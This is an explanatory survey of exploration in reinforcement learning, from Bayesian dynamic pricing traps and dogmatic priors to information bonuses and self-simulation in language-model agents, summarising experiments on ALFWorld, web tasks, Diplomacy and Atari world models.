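Economists have known of this result since Rothschild's *A two-armed bandit theory of market pricing* (1974), which studied a seller who does not know how customers respond to prices. According to *Bayesian Dynamic Pricing Policies* (Harrison, Keskin and Zeevi, 2010), Rothschild showed that a seller who has a finite set of prices and discounts future profits may never learn how customers respond, even when following the optimal policy. McLennan extended the result in 1984 to sellers who can choose any price in a range.

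Harrison and colleagues give an example of how learning can stop. The chance of a sale at price $p$ is either $1.4 - 0.9p$ or $0.8 - 0.3p$. The best price is about 0.78 in the first case and 1.33 in the second. At a price of 1, both formulas give a chance of 0.5, so the seller can't learn which is true from whether a customer buys at that price. A seller who gives the second formula a probability of two-thirds maximises expected revenue from the next customer by charging exactly 1. The result doesn't change that probability, so the seller charges 1 again, losing 8% of the achievable revenue if the first formula is true and 6% if the second is.

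This seller looks only one sale ahead. In *Some People Never Learn, Rationally*, Loertscher and McLennan (2020) prove that, under certain conditions, such traps survive even when the decision-maker plans for the benefits of learning, if the discount factor is small enough. When the discount factor is close to 1, choosing an action that reveals almost nothing is generally a mistake. In the two-armed example, a discount factor of 0.99 raises the possible gain from a second trial from 0.30 to 3.3, and the agent tries B again.

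An optimal policy here trades present reward against future reward, so an impatient agent may rationally stay ignorant. Being certain to find the best action is a separate requirement. Harrison and colleagues addressed this requirement with two simple variants of the short-sighted policy that avoid uninformative prices. For both, the expected loss relative to a seller who knew the truth stays below a fixed limit however many customers arrive. The variants did so well in simulations that they saw no practical point in computing the exact optimum.

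### Beliefs that rule out the trial

A belief-state planner also relies on its initial belief, or *prior*, which may be wrong. If the agent in the example starts by giving the good version of B only a 10% chance, it expects to lose 0.33 in reward by trying B once, and to gain at most 0.27 from perfect knowledge over the nine remaining rounds. It therefore never tries B or finds out that 10% was too low.

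Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, showed how far this can go. They studied AIXI, a theoretical agent Hutter introduced in 2000. AIXI starts by assigning some probability to every environment that a computer program could produce, then plans perfectly to maximize expected reward. Orseau had already shown, in 2010 and 2013, that AIXI does not always learn to act well, even with so broad a prior.

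The construction by Leike and Hutter starts from any computable policy $\pi$, such as "always take arm A". They add one environment to the mixture that behaves normally as long as the agent follows $\pi$, but gives a reward of 0 for ever after the first deviation. The agent's belief in this environment is $1/(1+\varepsilon)$, where $\varepsilon$ is a small number. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and so do the average rewards the agent expects. A deviation is therefore worth at most

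$$\frac{1}{1+\varepsilon} \times 0 + \frac{\varepsilon}{1+\varepsilon} \times 1 < \varepsilon$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the agent is about 99% sure that any deviation from $\pi$ ends in permanent punishment, so it follows $\pi$ as long as it expects an average reward above 0.01. While it follows $\pi$, the threatening environment and the normal ones predict the same observations, so the 99% never changes. Leike and Hutter call this a *dogmatic prior*. The agent falls into the same trap that Borkar and Varaiya found in certainty equivalence, even though it tracks all its uncertainty and plans for everything it might learn.

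According to *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), such a prior can keep AIXI on any bandit arm with a nonzero expected reward, so that it never explores. The example is extreme, since somebody has to design the prior to cause the failure. It still rules out a general guarantee, because even a perfect planner won't test a belief if its plan gives it no reason to. The usual remedies add exploration that does not depend on the agent's expected reward. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) mentions Thompson sampling, and Leike and Hutter also list optimism and agents that seek knowledge for its own sake.

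### A bonus for information

Most practical methods replace the value of information with a bonus added to the reward, which is easier to compute. *Incentivizing Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Deep Predictive Models* (Stadie, Levine and Abbeel, 2015) describes an early version for neural networks. The agent learned to predict the next screen of an Atari game in compressed form, and received a bonus proportional to its prediction error. In Bowling, the agent without a bonus settled on a throw that knocked down six pins per frame. The agent with the bonus soon predicted that outcome well, so the bonus for it shrank and the agent tried other throws.

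This agent can calculate the error only after it has taken the real step, so it learns to return to surprising places but cannot work out in advance where the surprises will be. In 2020, Sekar and colleagues introduced Plan2Explore, which gives the agent several predictors and uses their disagreement as the bonus. The agent can calculate disagreement for a step it has only imagined, so it can count future bonuses when choosing its current action, just as it counts predicted rewards. Disagreement also handles random events better than prediction error does. Prediction error stays high for a coin toss however many tosses the agent sees, but the predictors stop disagreeing once they have all learned that heads comes up half the time.

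*Explicit Explore-Exploit Algorithms in Continuous State Spaces* (Henaff, 2019) gives a guarantee for a related method. The agent keeps a set of models that fit its experience and looks for policies on which the models' predictions differ most. If the set contains the true model and the planner is perfect, the agent finds a near-optimal policy, and the experience it needs grows only polynomially with a measure of the problem's complexity.

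The idea also applies to models that people can read. In *Language and Experience*, Colas, Mills and colleagues (2025) built an agent that plays unfamiliar video games. It keeps 20 candidate sets of rules, each written as a short program that can run as a game. The agent scores interactions it could cause, such as touching a yellow object, by adding each one's expected contribution to winning to the disagreement among the 20 programs about what would happen. It then picks one as its goal, with probability proportional to its score.

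A bonus of this kind measures how much the agent would learn, which can differ greatly from how useful that knowledge would be. We can add a third arm, C, to the example, which is equally likely to pay 0.1 every time or 0.5 every time. One trial of C reveals which and yields one bit of information, while one trial of B yields about 0.4 bits on average. An agent that maximized information would prefer C, although C can never beat A's 0.6. A belief-state planner would ignore C because neither result could change its choice. An agent with a bonus therefore has to weight information against reward, and the right weight depends on the task.

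### Planning the order of exploration

Even with a good bonus, an agent may explore in a wasteful order. *Explicit Planning for Efficient Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Tang and Yao, 2019) illustrates this with a tower of $h$ floors. The agent starts at the bottom and can climb one floor per step. On any floor it can cross to the other side, where each floor has a slot machine with $m$ arms. It must then come down through all the machines below, pulling one arm on each floor. It needs $d$ samples of every arm.

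The efficient method is to climb to the top each time and sample a new arm on every floor on the way down, which takes $2hmd$ steps. R-MAX, the optimistic planner, values every unknown arm equally but discounts distant ones more, so it first exhausts the machine on the lowest floor. Then it does the same on the second floor, pulling a familiar arm on the first floor each time it comes down. This takes $h(h+1)md$ steps. In a tower of 50 floors, R-MAX needs about 25 times as many steps as the efficient method.

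Zhang and colleagues treat exploration as a separate planning problem. They add to the state a count of the samples the agent still needs of each action in each state, and minimise the expected number of steps until every count reaches zero. Solving this exactly is NP-hard even when every action's outcome is certain and the agent needs only one sample of each action in each state. The method also requires a model of how actions move the agent between states, which a learning agent has to estimate as it explores. Someone must also set the required number of samples in advance, so the agent plans how to collect the data efficiently without considering which data would affect its choices.

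### The same planner with and without information

Most comparisons of exploration methods change several things at once. Nuijten and de Vries (2026), in *Planning with Expected Free Energy in Learned World Models*, come closer to isolating the effect of planning for information. *Expected free energy* comes from active inference, a theory that began as an account of the brain. It scores a plan by how well the agent likes the observations it expects and by how much it expects to learn. Leaving out constants, their agent chooses the plan that minimises

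$$\sum_{t=1}^{40} \mathbb{E}\big[-r_t - I_t\big]$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ of a simulated future and $I_t$ is the expected information about the agent's world model.

The world model consists of neural networks whose last layers hold probability distributions instead of fixed weights, which gives the information a simple formula. The part for the effects of actions is $\tfrac{d}{2}\log(1 + \phi^\top S \phi)$, where $d$ is the size of the model's internal state, $\phi$ is a list of features describing a state and an action, and $S$ summarises the data so far. This term is small if the agent has seen similar features before and large otherwise.

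The agent learned four classic control tasks from scratch: swinging up a pendulum, driving an underpowered car up a hill, raising the tip of a two-link arm (an acrobot) above a line, and swinging up a pole on a moving cart. The reward was the same everywhere except near the goal. For comparison, Nuijten and de Vries ran the same agent without $I_t$. They also added a disagreement bonus to PETS, an established planner that uses several networks, and ran that. The table shows the share of time spent in the goal region during the tenth episode, averaged over ten runs.

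| Task | With information | Without information | PETS with its best bonus | Random play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 75% | 0% | 27% | 3% |
| Mountain car | 38% | 0% | 33% | 32% |
| Acrobot | 21% | 0% | 13% | 3% |
| Cart-pole | 89% | 89% | 42% | 5% |

On three tasks, the agent that planned only for reward did worse than random play. Its simulations reached 40 steps ahead, and if none of them came near the goal, every plan had the same predicted reward. With no reason to prefer any movement, the agent stayed near its starting position. On the acrobot, it visited 0.2% of the possible states by the tenth episode, compared with 17% for the agent with the information term. On the cart-pole, both agents found the goal because random movements swing the light pole through the upright position in half of all episodes. When Nuijten and de Vries used rewards that increased steadily towards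 the goal, the reward-only agent also solved both tasks they tested, the pendulum and the cart-pole, in all ten runs.

The information term shrank on its own as the agent learned. After one episode on the pendulum, it was nearly three times as large in unvisited states as in visited ones. By the tenth episode it added only about 0.03 per step, while the reward differed by almost 7 between the goal and everywhere else.

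The mountain car result is weaker than the table suggests. In this version, a car that passes the hilltop stays there unless it drives back, which is why random play does so well. The agent without the information term reached the goal by luck in the first episode of five of its ten runs, and never after the second episode. Nuijten and de Vries conclude only that it stopped exploring once its model had become accurate. They had planned to count successes, but changed the measure after the runs because random play met the criterion for the acrobot in most episodes. The original counts support the same conclusion about the information term. On three tasks, the agent with the term had ten successes and the agent without it had none, while both had ten on the cart-pole.

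Neither version of the agent stores values, so neither can account for a reward more than 40 simulated steps ahead. The reward-only version is therefore probably weaker than a Dyna-style agent that has reached the goal once by chance. MBPO, which learns values from simulated steps, spent 23% of its time at the goal on the pendulum and 21% on the mountain car, but only 2% on the acrobot.

Nuijten and de Vries call their results a proof of concept. The agent knows the reward function in advance, retrains its networks on all its data every 100 steps, and has worked only on tasks with a few numbers as input. On a cart-pole with walls near the cart, it failed in all six runs, as did every other method, because its smooth model could not represent a collision. The formula also counts the same information at every step the agent spends in an unfamiliar region, although the agent would learn much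 less from a second visit than from the first.

The agent has no separate exploration weight, but the scale of the reward has the same effect. Making information up to ten times less important changed little on the three tasks tested. Making it ten times more important led some runs to keep exploring instead of staying at the goal, and only two of six runs succeeded on the cart-pole. One setting worked for all four tasks, whereas the best bonus weight for PETS ranged from 0 to 10. Nuijten and de Vries expect the right scale to change on larger problems.

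### Exploration learned from reward alone

An agent may also learn to explore without calculating beliefs or information. In *meta-reinforcement learning*, it practises on many related tasks and carries a memory from one episode to the next. This memory has the same role as the history $h$ in the Bayes-adaptive process. If the agent learns the value of each action given its memory, including reward from later episodes, then trying B while the memory is empty should have a high value because it tends to lead to more reward.

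Rentschler and Roberts (2025), in *Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration*, proposed that three conditions are needed for an agent trained on a greedy objective to explore. The same task must recur, so that knowledge stays useful. The agent must remember earlier episodes. And training must credit early actions for rewards in later episodes. They call the objective greedy because it contains only reward.

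They fine-tuned Llama 3.2 3B, a small language model, to predict action values in three-armed bandits and in small grids with holes and a goal. Each task lasted 30 episodes on average. They then removed one condition at a time. In the table, a score of 0 matches random play and 1 matches an agent that knows the task.

| Version | Bandits | Grids |
|---|---|---|
| All three conditions | 0.70 | 0.67 |
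| A new task every episode | 0.04 | −0.05 |
| Very short memory | −0.05 | 0.00 |
| No credit for later episodes | No clear drop | 0.41 |

With all three conditions, the agent did better in the bandits than Thompson sampling, which scored 0.61. Without recurring tasks or memory, its advantage over random play disappeared. The experiments weaken the case for the third condition, credit for later episodes, because the agent explored the bandits about as well without it. Rentschler and Roberts suspect, but have not established, that the network's value estimates vary with the details of its memory in a way that resembles random draws from a belief, so that choosing the highest estimate works like Thompson sampling. In the grids, however, where the payoff takes several steps to reach, credit for later episodes raised the score from 0.41 to 0.67.

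The agent did not have to collect its own training data, which came entirely from random actions. Rentschler and Roberts also filled its memory with random play before each test, which may have supplied some of the variety in its choices. Its exploration was patchy. In some runs it found a goal by chance and stopped exploring, and in others it never found one. On the one grid for which Rentschler and Roberts chart its movements, it spent about 73% of its steps after the seventh episode on the starting square and the square below it, and many of those steps were wasted walking into walls.

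## What simulation can add without new data

An agent that plans for information can work out that a trial is worth making, but not how the trial will turn out. The results of a simulation come from the model, and the model comes from the agent's data and built-in assumptions. If nothing else goes into the simulation except random numbers, then for any fact about the environment

$$P(\text{fact} \mid \text{data, simulated results}) = P(\text{fact} \mid \text{data})$$

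where "data" includes the assumptions. However often the agent runs its model, the probability it should give to a wall across the row stays the same. Simulation draws out what the model already implies and cannot reveal a fact that the model lacks.

In *When to use parametric models in reinforcement learning?*, van Hasselt, Hessel and Aslanides (2019) use "learning" only for updates that depend on newly observed experience. They use "planning" for any method that improves predictions or behaviour by doing more computation on data the agent already has.

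### A shortcut and a closed box

Suppose the agent in the worked example has an accurate map showing that the row to the goal is open. The map already implies that going right is the shortest route, but the agent's estimate for "right" stays at 0 until it simulates the three moves. The simulation adds no information about the grid, but it changes that estimate, so the agent takes a different route.

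Without the map, the result of the same simulation depends on the model's assumptions about the row. A thousand simulated walks that all reach the goal are not evidence that the row is open, because they all rely on the assumption that it is.

Now suppose the agent faces two closed boxes that look the same from the outside. One contains a reward of 1 in every episode, and the other is always empty. If the agent simulates opening the left box, it will find the reward in about half the runs, however many it makes, so it has to actually open a box to find out where the reward is. An agent that trusted a single simulated run would be confident about the contents and wrong half the time.

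### Conclusions the agent has not drawn

The equation describes an ideal reasoner that has already drawn every conclusion from its data. Real agents have limited time and computing power, so they don't draw most of these conclusions.

*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) discusses AlphaZero, which plays better than any human but learned without any human games. It started with only the rules of its games and a learning algorithm, both of which are short. By the standard measures, deterministic processing cannot add meaningful information, so AlphaZero's large network should contain hardly any, despite how well it plays.

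Finzi and colleagues resolve this by making information depend on the observer. A short program and a secret starting number fix every digit that a pseudorandom generator produces, but the digits look random to anyone who lacks the number and has limited computing time. The researchers define *epiplexity* as the amount of structure that an observer with limited computation can extract from data, and show that computation alone can increase it. They add that high epiplexity does not guarantee that the structure is useful for any particular task.

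A greedy agent acts on the values it has calculated, so anything its data implies but it hasn't yet worked out cannot affect its choices. Working it out through simulation may send the agent somewhere new, where it collects data that no simulation could have supplied. Van Hasselt and colleagues note that even a wrongly predicted shortcut can help, because the trip corrects the model and gives the agent the sustained, directed behaviour that exploration requires. When they let a Q-learning agent search ahead with a learned model in a four-room grid, deeper search reduced the number of real steps it needed.

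A model adds little if the agent uses it only to predict the outcomes of steps it has already taken. Van Hasselt and colleagues point out that a perfect model used this way gives the same updates as replaying stored experience. On Atari games, an agent that only replayed its experience outperformed an earlier model-based agent with less experience and computation.

### Wrong values for positions the agent never played

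An agent given the rules of tic-tac-toe could search every continuation and play perfectly without practice. *Agents Explore the Environment Beyond Good Actions to Improve Their Model* tested agents based on MuZero, which have to learn the game by playing against themselves. As these agents improve, they stop making bad moves and no longer see the positions that follow, but they still need correct values for those positions when an opponent makes a mistake.

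The study compared two groups of agents, one that followed its planned policy during training and one that explored more. The exploring agents began each training game with more random choices, then switched back to the planned policy at a random point. They learned values only from the part of the game after the switch, so the early moves did not distort their estimates of good play.

After 1,000 rounds of training, agents without the extra exploration made an average of 340 ± 80 bad decisions across all the decisions that can arise in the game, while agents with it made 0.8 ± 0.3. Each average covers ten training runs, and the margins are 99% confidence intervals.

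To look for the cause, the study examined a single game in which the second move was a mistake. An agent trained without the extra exploration failed to exploit the mistake and made a losing move, because its network wrongly rated that move as good. Planning with these wrong values could not lead it to the right decision. The paper presents this as a plausible cause without claiming statistical significance. The difference in total bad decisions does not depend on this one game, but the experiment covers only tic-tac-toe.

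The idea for the study came from an attack on KataGo, a professional-level Go program. An amateur-level opponent beat KataGo by steering games into positions that KataGo never reached in self-play. KataGo has the exact rules of Go, so in principle it could have calculated the right replies, but it didn't search far enough to find them and relied on poor value estimates instead. More computation could have helped KataGo, but the tic-tac-toe agents also needed games they had not played.

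### Imagining outcomes in words

An agent built on a language model can look ahead through *self-simulation*, in which the model predicts in text what each of the agent's candidate actions would lead to. *Is Your LLM Secretly a World Model of the Internet?* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduces WebDreamer, a web agent that does this before every step.

WebDreamer proposes several actions for the current page and drops those that look irrelevant. For each remaining action, a language model describes how the page would change. A language model then scores the result as 1 if the task would be complete, 0.5 if the agent would be on track, and 0 if the action looks wrong. The agent averages each action's scores over several simulations, takes the action with the highest average, and repeats the process on the resulting real page. Trying every action for real would be risky on the web, where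 a click may submit an order.

With GPT-4o, a leading model of 2024, this loop raised success on 100 tasks on real websites from 26% to 37%. The gain is only about 1.7 standard errors if the two runs are independent, so its size is uncertain. On 233 tasks on resettable copies of websites, success rose from 17.6% to 23.6%. A tree search that collected new data by trying actions for real and then undoing them reached 26.2%, but it needed about three times as many steps as WebDreamer, which collected no new data.

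Gu and colleagues got the best results by simulating only one step ahead. With two or three steps, the model began to propose actions that its own predicted page did not offer, and every path started to look promising. A version that scored the actions without simulating them did only slightly better than an agent that did not plan, which they took as evidence that simulation caused the gain. However, removing the simulation also removed the text describing each action, and that text might help even if its predictions are wrong.

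*Imagine-then-Plan* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lets the agent decide how many steps to imagine. Without further training, Qwen3-8B completed 41.4% of tasks in the household game ALFWorld with this method, compared with 19.3% when it alternated between reasoning and acting. A version trained with reinforcement learning reached 88.6%, compared with 82.1% for the best competing training method. With Llama 3.1 8B, the lead over the best competitor was only about one percentage point. Success peaked at three imagined steps, while the accuracy of the imagined facts fell with every additional step.

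These gains come partly from the world model's training data. Liu and colleagues trained the model on expert demonstrations and on an agent's attempts in the same environments, so even the agent without further training could use data that the comparison agent lacked. When they replaced the world model with the much larger DeepSeek-V3.2, which had no such training, that agent did noticeably worse.

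### The same decisions with different notes

In *Self-Simulation as Knowledge Restatement in LLM Agents* (December 2026), Chen and Chen separated the effect of a prediction from the effect of having extra text. They collected 1,590 decisions from ALFWorld games. Each offered four actions, one of which the agent could not carry out, such as taking an object from a cupboard it had already left. A planning program that knew the location of every object calculated how many steps would remain after each action, so they could grade every choice exactly. Picking at random would be right about 26% of the time.

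In Chen and Chen's experiment, a language model read a short note about each action and rated the action from 1 to 9, and the agent took the action with the highest rating. Only the notes varied. Some were placebos, such as neutral filler text of the same length as the simulation. Without notes, Llama-3.1-8B chose correctly 67.7% of the time, and Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-31B each did so 85.3% of the time. The table shows the change in percentage points for each kind of note.

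| Note on each action | Llama-8B | Qwen-27B | Gemma-31B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filler text | −1.1 | −0.2 | −0.1 |
| The purpose of the action | +1.9 | +1.0 | +1.8 |
| Self-simulation | −1.2 | −0.2 | +0.1 |
| Self-simulation of a different action | −5.2 | −7.1 | −8.2 |
| True outcome, success and failure swapped | −9.7 | −7.5 | −9.8 |
| True outcome, newly seen objects hidden | +7.2 | +2.6 | +2.5 |
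| True outcome | +11.0 | +8.4 | +8.1 |

True outcomes in the notes helped the models and false ones hurt, so the models were clearly using the notes. Their own simulations had almost no effect, and the ratings with and without them were nearly the same, with correlations of 0.94 to 0.97.

Chen and Chen trace this to whether the simulation correctly predicted which actions were possible. Llama-8B described 86% of the impossible actions as succeeding. In one game, it stood at a garbage can containing the CD it needed. It rated taking the CD at 7.34 and going to the garbage can, where it already was, at 6.82. Its simulation then described arriving and seeing the CD, which raised the rating of the pointless move to 7.47, so the agent chose that move. The game's real reply, "Nothing happens", would have lowered the rating to 5.04.

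The larger models described only about a quarter of impossible actions as succeeding, but most of their correct warnings were redundant. Qwen-27B's simulation predicted the failure 84% of the time when the model had already given the impossible action the lowest rating, but only 62% of the time in the remaining decisions, where a warning could have changed more. The figures for Gemma-31B were almost the same.

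### Untried drawers and cupboards

In 572 of the decisions, the best action was to go to or open a place the agent had not yet seen. True outcomes raised accuracy on these decisions by 18 to 21 points, about twice the overall gain. Self-simulation changed accuracy by between −3.0 and +2.1 points. As with the closed box, a model can know that mugs are often in cupboards without knowing whether this cupboard contains one.

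Self-simulation helped over complete games. Chen and Chen ran 134 games of up to 40 steps each, with layouts the agents had not seen. At each step the agent proposed up to four actions, and the model rated them with or without notes. Another kind of note contained no prediction, only what the agent had last seen at the place in question or a statement that it had not been there.

| Method | Success, Qwen-27B | Moves back to places already visited, Qwen-27B | Success, Gemma-31B |
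|---|---|---|---|
| Model's first choice, no rating | 74.6% | 51% | 77.6% |
| Rating without notes | 81.3% | 39% | 70.9% |
| The purpose of the action | 86.6% | 31% | 73.9% |
| Past observations | 87.3% | 29% | 72.4% |
| Self-simulation | 90.3% | 32% | 76.9% |
| Self-simulation of a different action | 76.1% | 40% | Not tested |
| True outcome | 88.8% | 35% | 77.6% |

For Qwen-27B, self-simulation raised success by 9.0 points, from 81.3% to 90.3%. Past observations alone raised it by 6.0 points. Simulated outcomes helped as much as true ones, although most of the objects the model imagined were not there. Chen and Chen explain that without a note, the model has to search a long history to work out what a bare command such as "go to shelf 3" implies. A note puts the relevant knowledge next to the action when the model has to choose. In the single decisions, the model was already using what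 it knew about the four actions, so repeating that knowledge made no difference.

When Qwen-27B followed a simulation that placed the target object somewhere it had not visited, the object was there 32% of the time, compared with 16% for first visits without notes. The simulations therefore carried useful general knowledge about where people keep things, which helped the agent decide where to look first.

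In one game, the agent had to find a watch. Without notes, it searched shelves 1 to 12, opened two cabinets and a safe, then searched all 12 shelves again and ran out of steps. With self-simulation, it imagined one watch on an armchair and another on a dresser. The armchair had no watch, and the agent never went to the dresser, which did have one. But it kept trying new, plausible places, found a watch in a drawer, and finished in 16 steps.

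Notes on past observations reduced the agent's return visits slightly more than self-simulation did. An agent that neglects untried actions may therefore benefit from a simple record of what it has and has not tried, which takes less computation to produce than imagined outcomes.

The differences between the better notes are small. Self-simulation solved only four more games than past observations did, and each method had a single run. For Gemma-31B, self-simulation's gain of 6.0 points only made up for the loss from rating the actions without notes, which had made the model worse than simply following its first choice. The study covers one predictable text game, one-step lookahead and models of up to 31 billion parameters, so the strongest models of late 2026 may behave differently.

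### Plans that succeed only in the model

Other people's decisions can also be hidden facts. In the board game Diplomacy, seven players write their orders in secret, and all the orders take effect at once. In *From Single-Actor Environments to Multi-Actor Event Worlds* (October 2026), Ni, Liu and colleagues trained language models on recorded games and asked them to predict the next board. A trained Qwen3-8B predicted the whole board correctly 65.1% of the time when given everyone's orders, but 20.8% of the time when given only one player's. Larger models and longer histories helped little.

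The missing orders also affected predictions for actions that a player had never taken. Ni and colleagues changed the agent's orders and used the game's rules engine to calculate the true result. When the change had no effect on the board, the trained models still predicted an effect in 52% and 60% of cases, depending on model size. Giving them the other players' orders lowered these figures to 33% and 29%. Without those orders, a model's predictions for the original and changed orders may include different moves by the opponents, and the resulting difference is then mistaken for an effect of the agent's change.

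An agent then planned whole games inside the models. When the models were not given the opponents' orders, the agent succeeded more often inside the trained models and GPT-6-Sol than in the real game. When Ni and colleagues replayed the same plans in the rules engine, those plans succeeded far less often than plans made with the engine. Giving the agent more candidate orders raised the predicted gain but not the real one, because the agent was exploiting model errors, as described earlier. When the model was given every player's orders, choosing among ten candidates worked nearly as well with the best trained model as with the engine.

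Imagined games were more useful for training. Ni and colleagues trained a small model to copy the agent's orders from successful games. After learning from 1,000 real games, the small model held on to its territory in 47.5% of test games, compared with 43.0% after 1,000 imagined ones. Training on both sets raised this to 53.5%, almost the same as the 54.0% for 2,000 real games, while 2,000 imagined games alone gave only 47.5%. The model that imagined the games had learned from 320,000 recorded moves, so the imagined games reflected real data as well as the model's guesses.

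### Programs that the real game can check

A world model can also be a program. In *Mind-Studio* (Dong, Zheng and colleagues, June 2026), a language model wrote playable Python versions of four Atari games, using recorded play and a file describing the objects, the legal actions and the fixed layout, such as the positions of walls. Such a program can simulate any available action, including one the agent has never taken in that situation.

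The researchers checked these predictions by trying each available action from the same moment in both the program and the real game, holding it for 8 frames, or 16 in *Skiing*. A prediction counted as correct only if the player ended up on the same pixel in both. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, a maze game, the program correctly predicted the result of 48.7% of the actions that the agent went on to take. PoE-World, an earlier method that combines many small programmed rules, did so for 0.3%.

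The program was less accurate in less familiar situations. On states from a session of random play that was not used to build it, it correctly predicted the results of only 16% of the actions taken. It also compared less favourably with a language model predicting in words when all available actions were counted. While the agent was playing, the program correctly predicted the results of 25% of these actions and the language model 31%. But the language model's score came mostly from actions that leave the player standing still, and it got every movement to the left or right wrong.

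More accurate predictions did not always improve play. With the same planning model, the agent reached five of the eight goals in *Montezuma's Revenge* whether its predictions came from the program, PoE-World or a language model. Dong and colleagues compared pairs of prediction sources across all four games and five planning models. The more accurate source did better in 16 of 56 pairs, the same in 28 and worse in 12. Each result comes from a single run, and some are clearly noisy. In the shooting game *Assault*, one planning model scored 84 with the program's predictions but 21 with perfect predictions from the real game.

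The program always gives the same result for the same action, so it cannot represent enemies that appear or move at random. Its errors are easier to find than those of a model that predicts in words, because researchers can see which action failed and read the rule responsible. But this check requires a real game that they can copy and restart at any point. An agent with the same access could try its actions in that game and would not need the program.

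### Where a simulator gets outside knowledge

A simulator can give an agent new information if it draws on facts the agent lacks, such as facts another model has learned. When Chen and Chen gave Llama-8B simulations written by Qwen-27B, its accuracy rose by 5.0 points, whereas its own simulations had lowered it by 1.2. It also chose impossible actions in 12.5% of decisions instead of 20.7%. But outside knowledge helps only if it is better than what the agent already has. Llama-8B's simulations lowered Qwen-27B's accuracy by 3.3 points and Gemma-31B's by 2.5.

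Pretraining is another source of knowledge. A language model trained on text about many shops and kitchens can make reasonable predictions about a website or a room it has never encountered. An agent that starts from nothing doesn't have this outside data. But if the same language model also chooses the actions, simulation can only help it use its existing knowledge at the right moment.

Further training on real interactions does add facts. Gu and colleagues trained a small model on 3.1 million recorded web interactions. When it replaced the untrained version as WebDreamer's simulator, success on the 100 real-website tasks rose from 31% to 35%. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of world models that work in text, cites a study in which models trained on 40,000 to 70,000 recorded runs per environment predicted the next state correctly about 99% of the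 time in structured environments such as ALFWorld.

The survey distinguishes between language models that predict the next state themselves and those that write a program to predict it. Running a program adds reliable calculation, which can reveal consequences that a language model would get wrong in words. But the program still needs facts to work from, which in Mind-Studio came from recorded play and the description file. Without that file, the share of correct one-frame predictions in *Montezuma's Revenge* fell from 46% to 24% with one program-writing model, though only from 31% to 30% with another. In a rules engine such as the one for Diplomacy, the facts came from programmers who knew the rules.

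The best source is a copy of the environment, since trying an action there reveals its true outcome, but agents do not always use one. In experiments by Qian and colleagues, some models consulted the exact simulator in fewer than 1% of cases. Larger GPT models consulted it less often than smaller ones. The Llama models used it most but gained little. Chen and Chen's agents received the true outcome of every action automatically, which may explain why they benefited more.

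Some agents combine prediction with small real tests. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Failure Recovery via Belief Updates and World Modeling for Long-Horizon Agents*, built an agent that recovers from failed computer tasks. A language model suggests what might have gone wrong and estimates how much each repair would help. The agent runs a diagnostic command in a temporary copy of the system and attempts a specific repair only if the result fits the suspected cause. On 113 tasks, it scored 5.1 percentage points higher than a standard agent that kept working. It also had saved checkpoints and a memory of failed attempts, so the diagnostic tests may account for only part of the gain.
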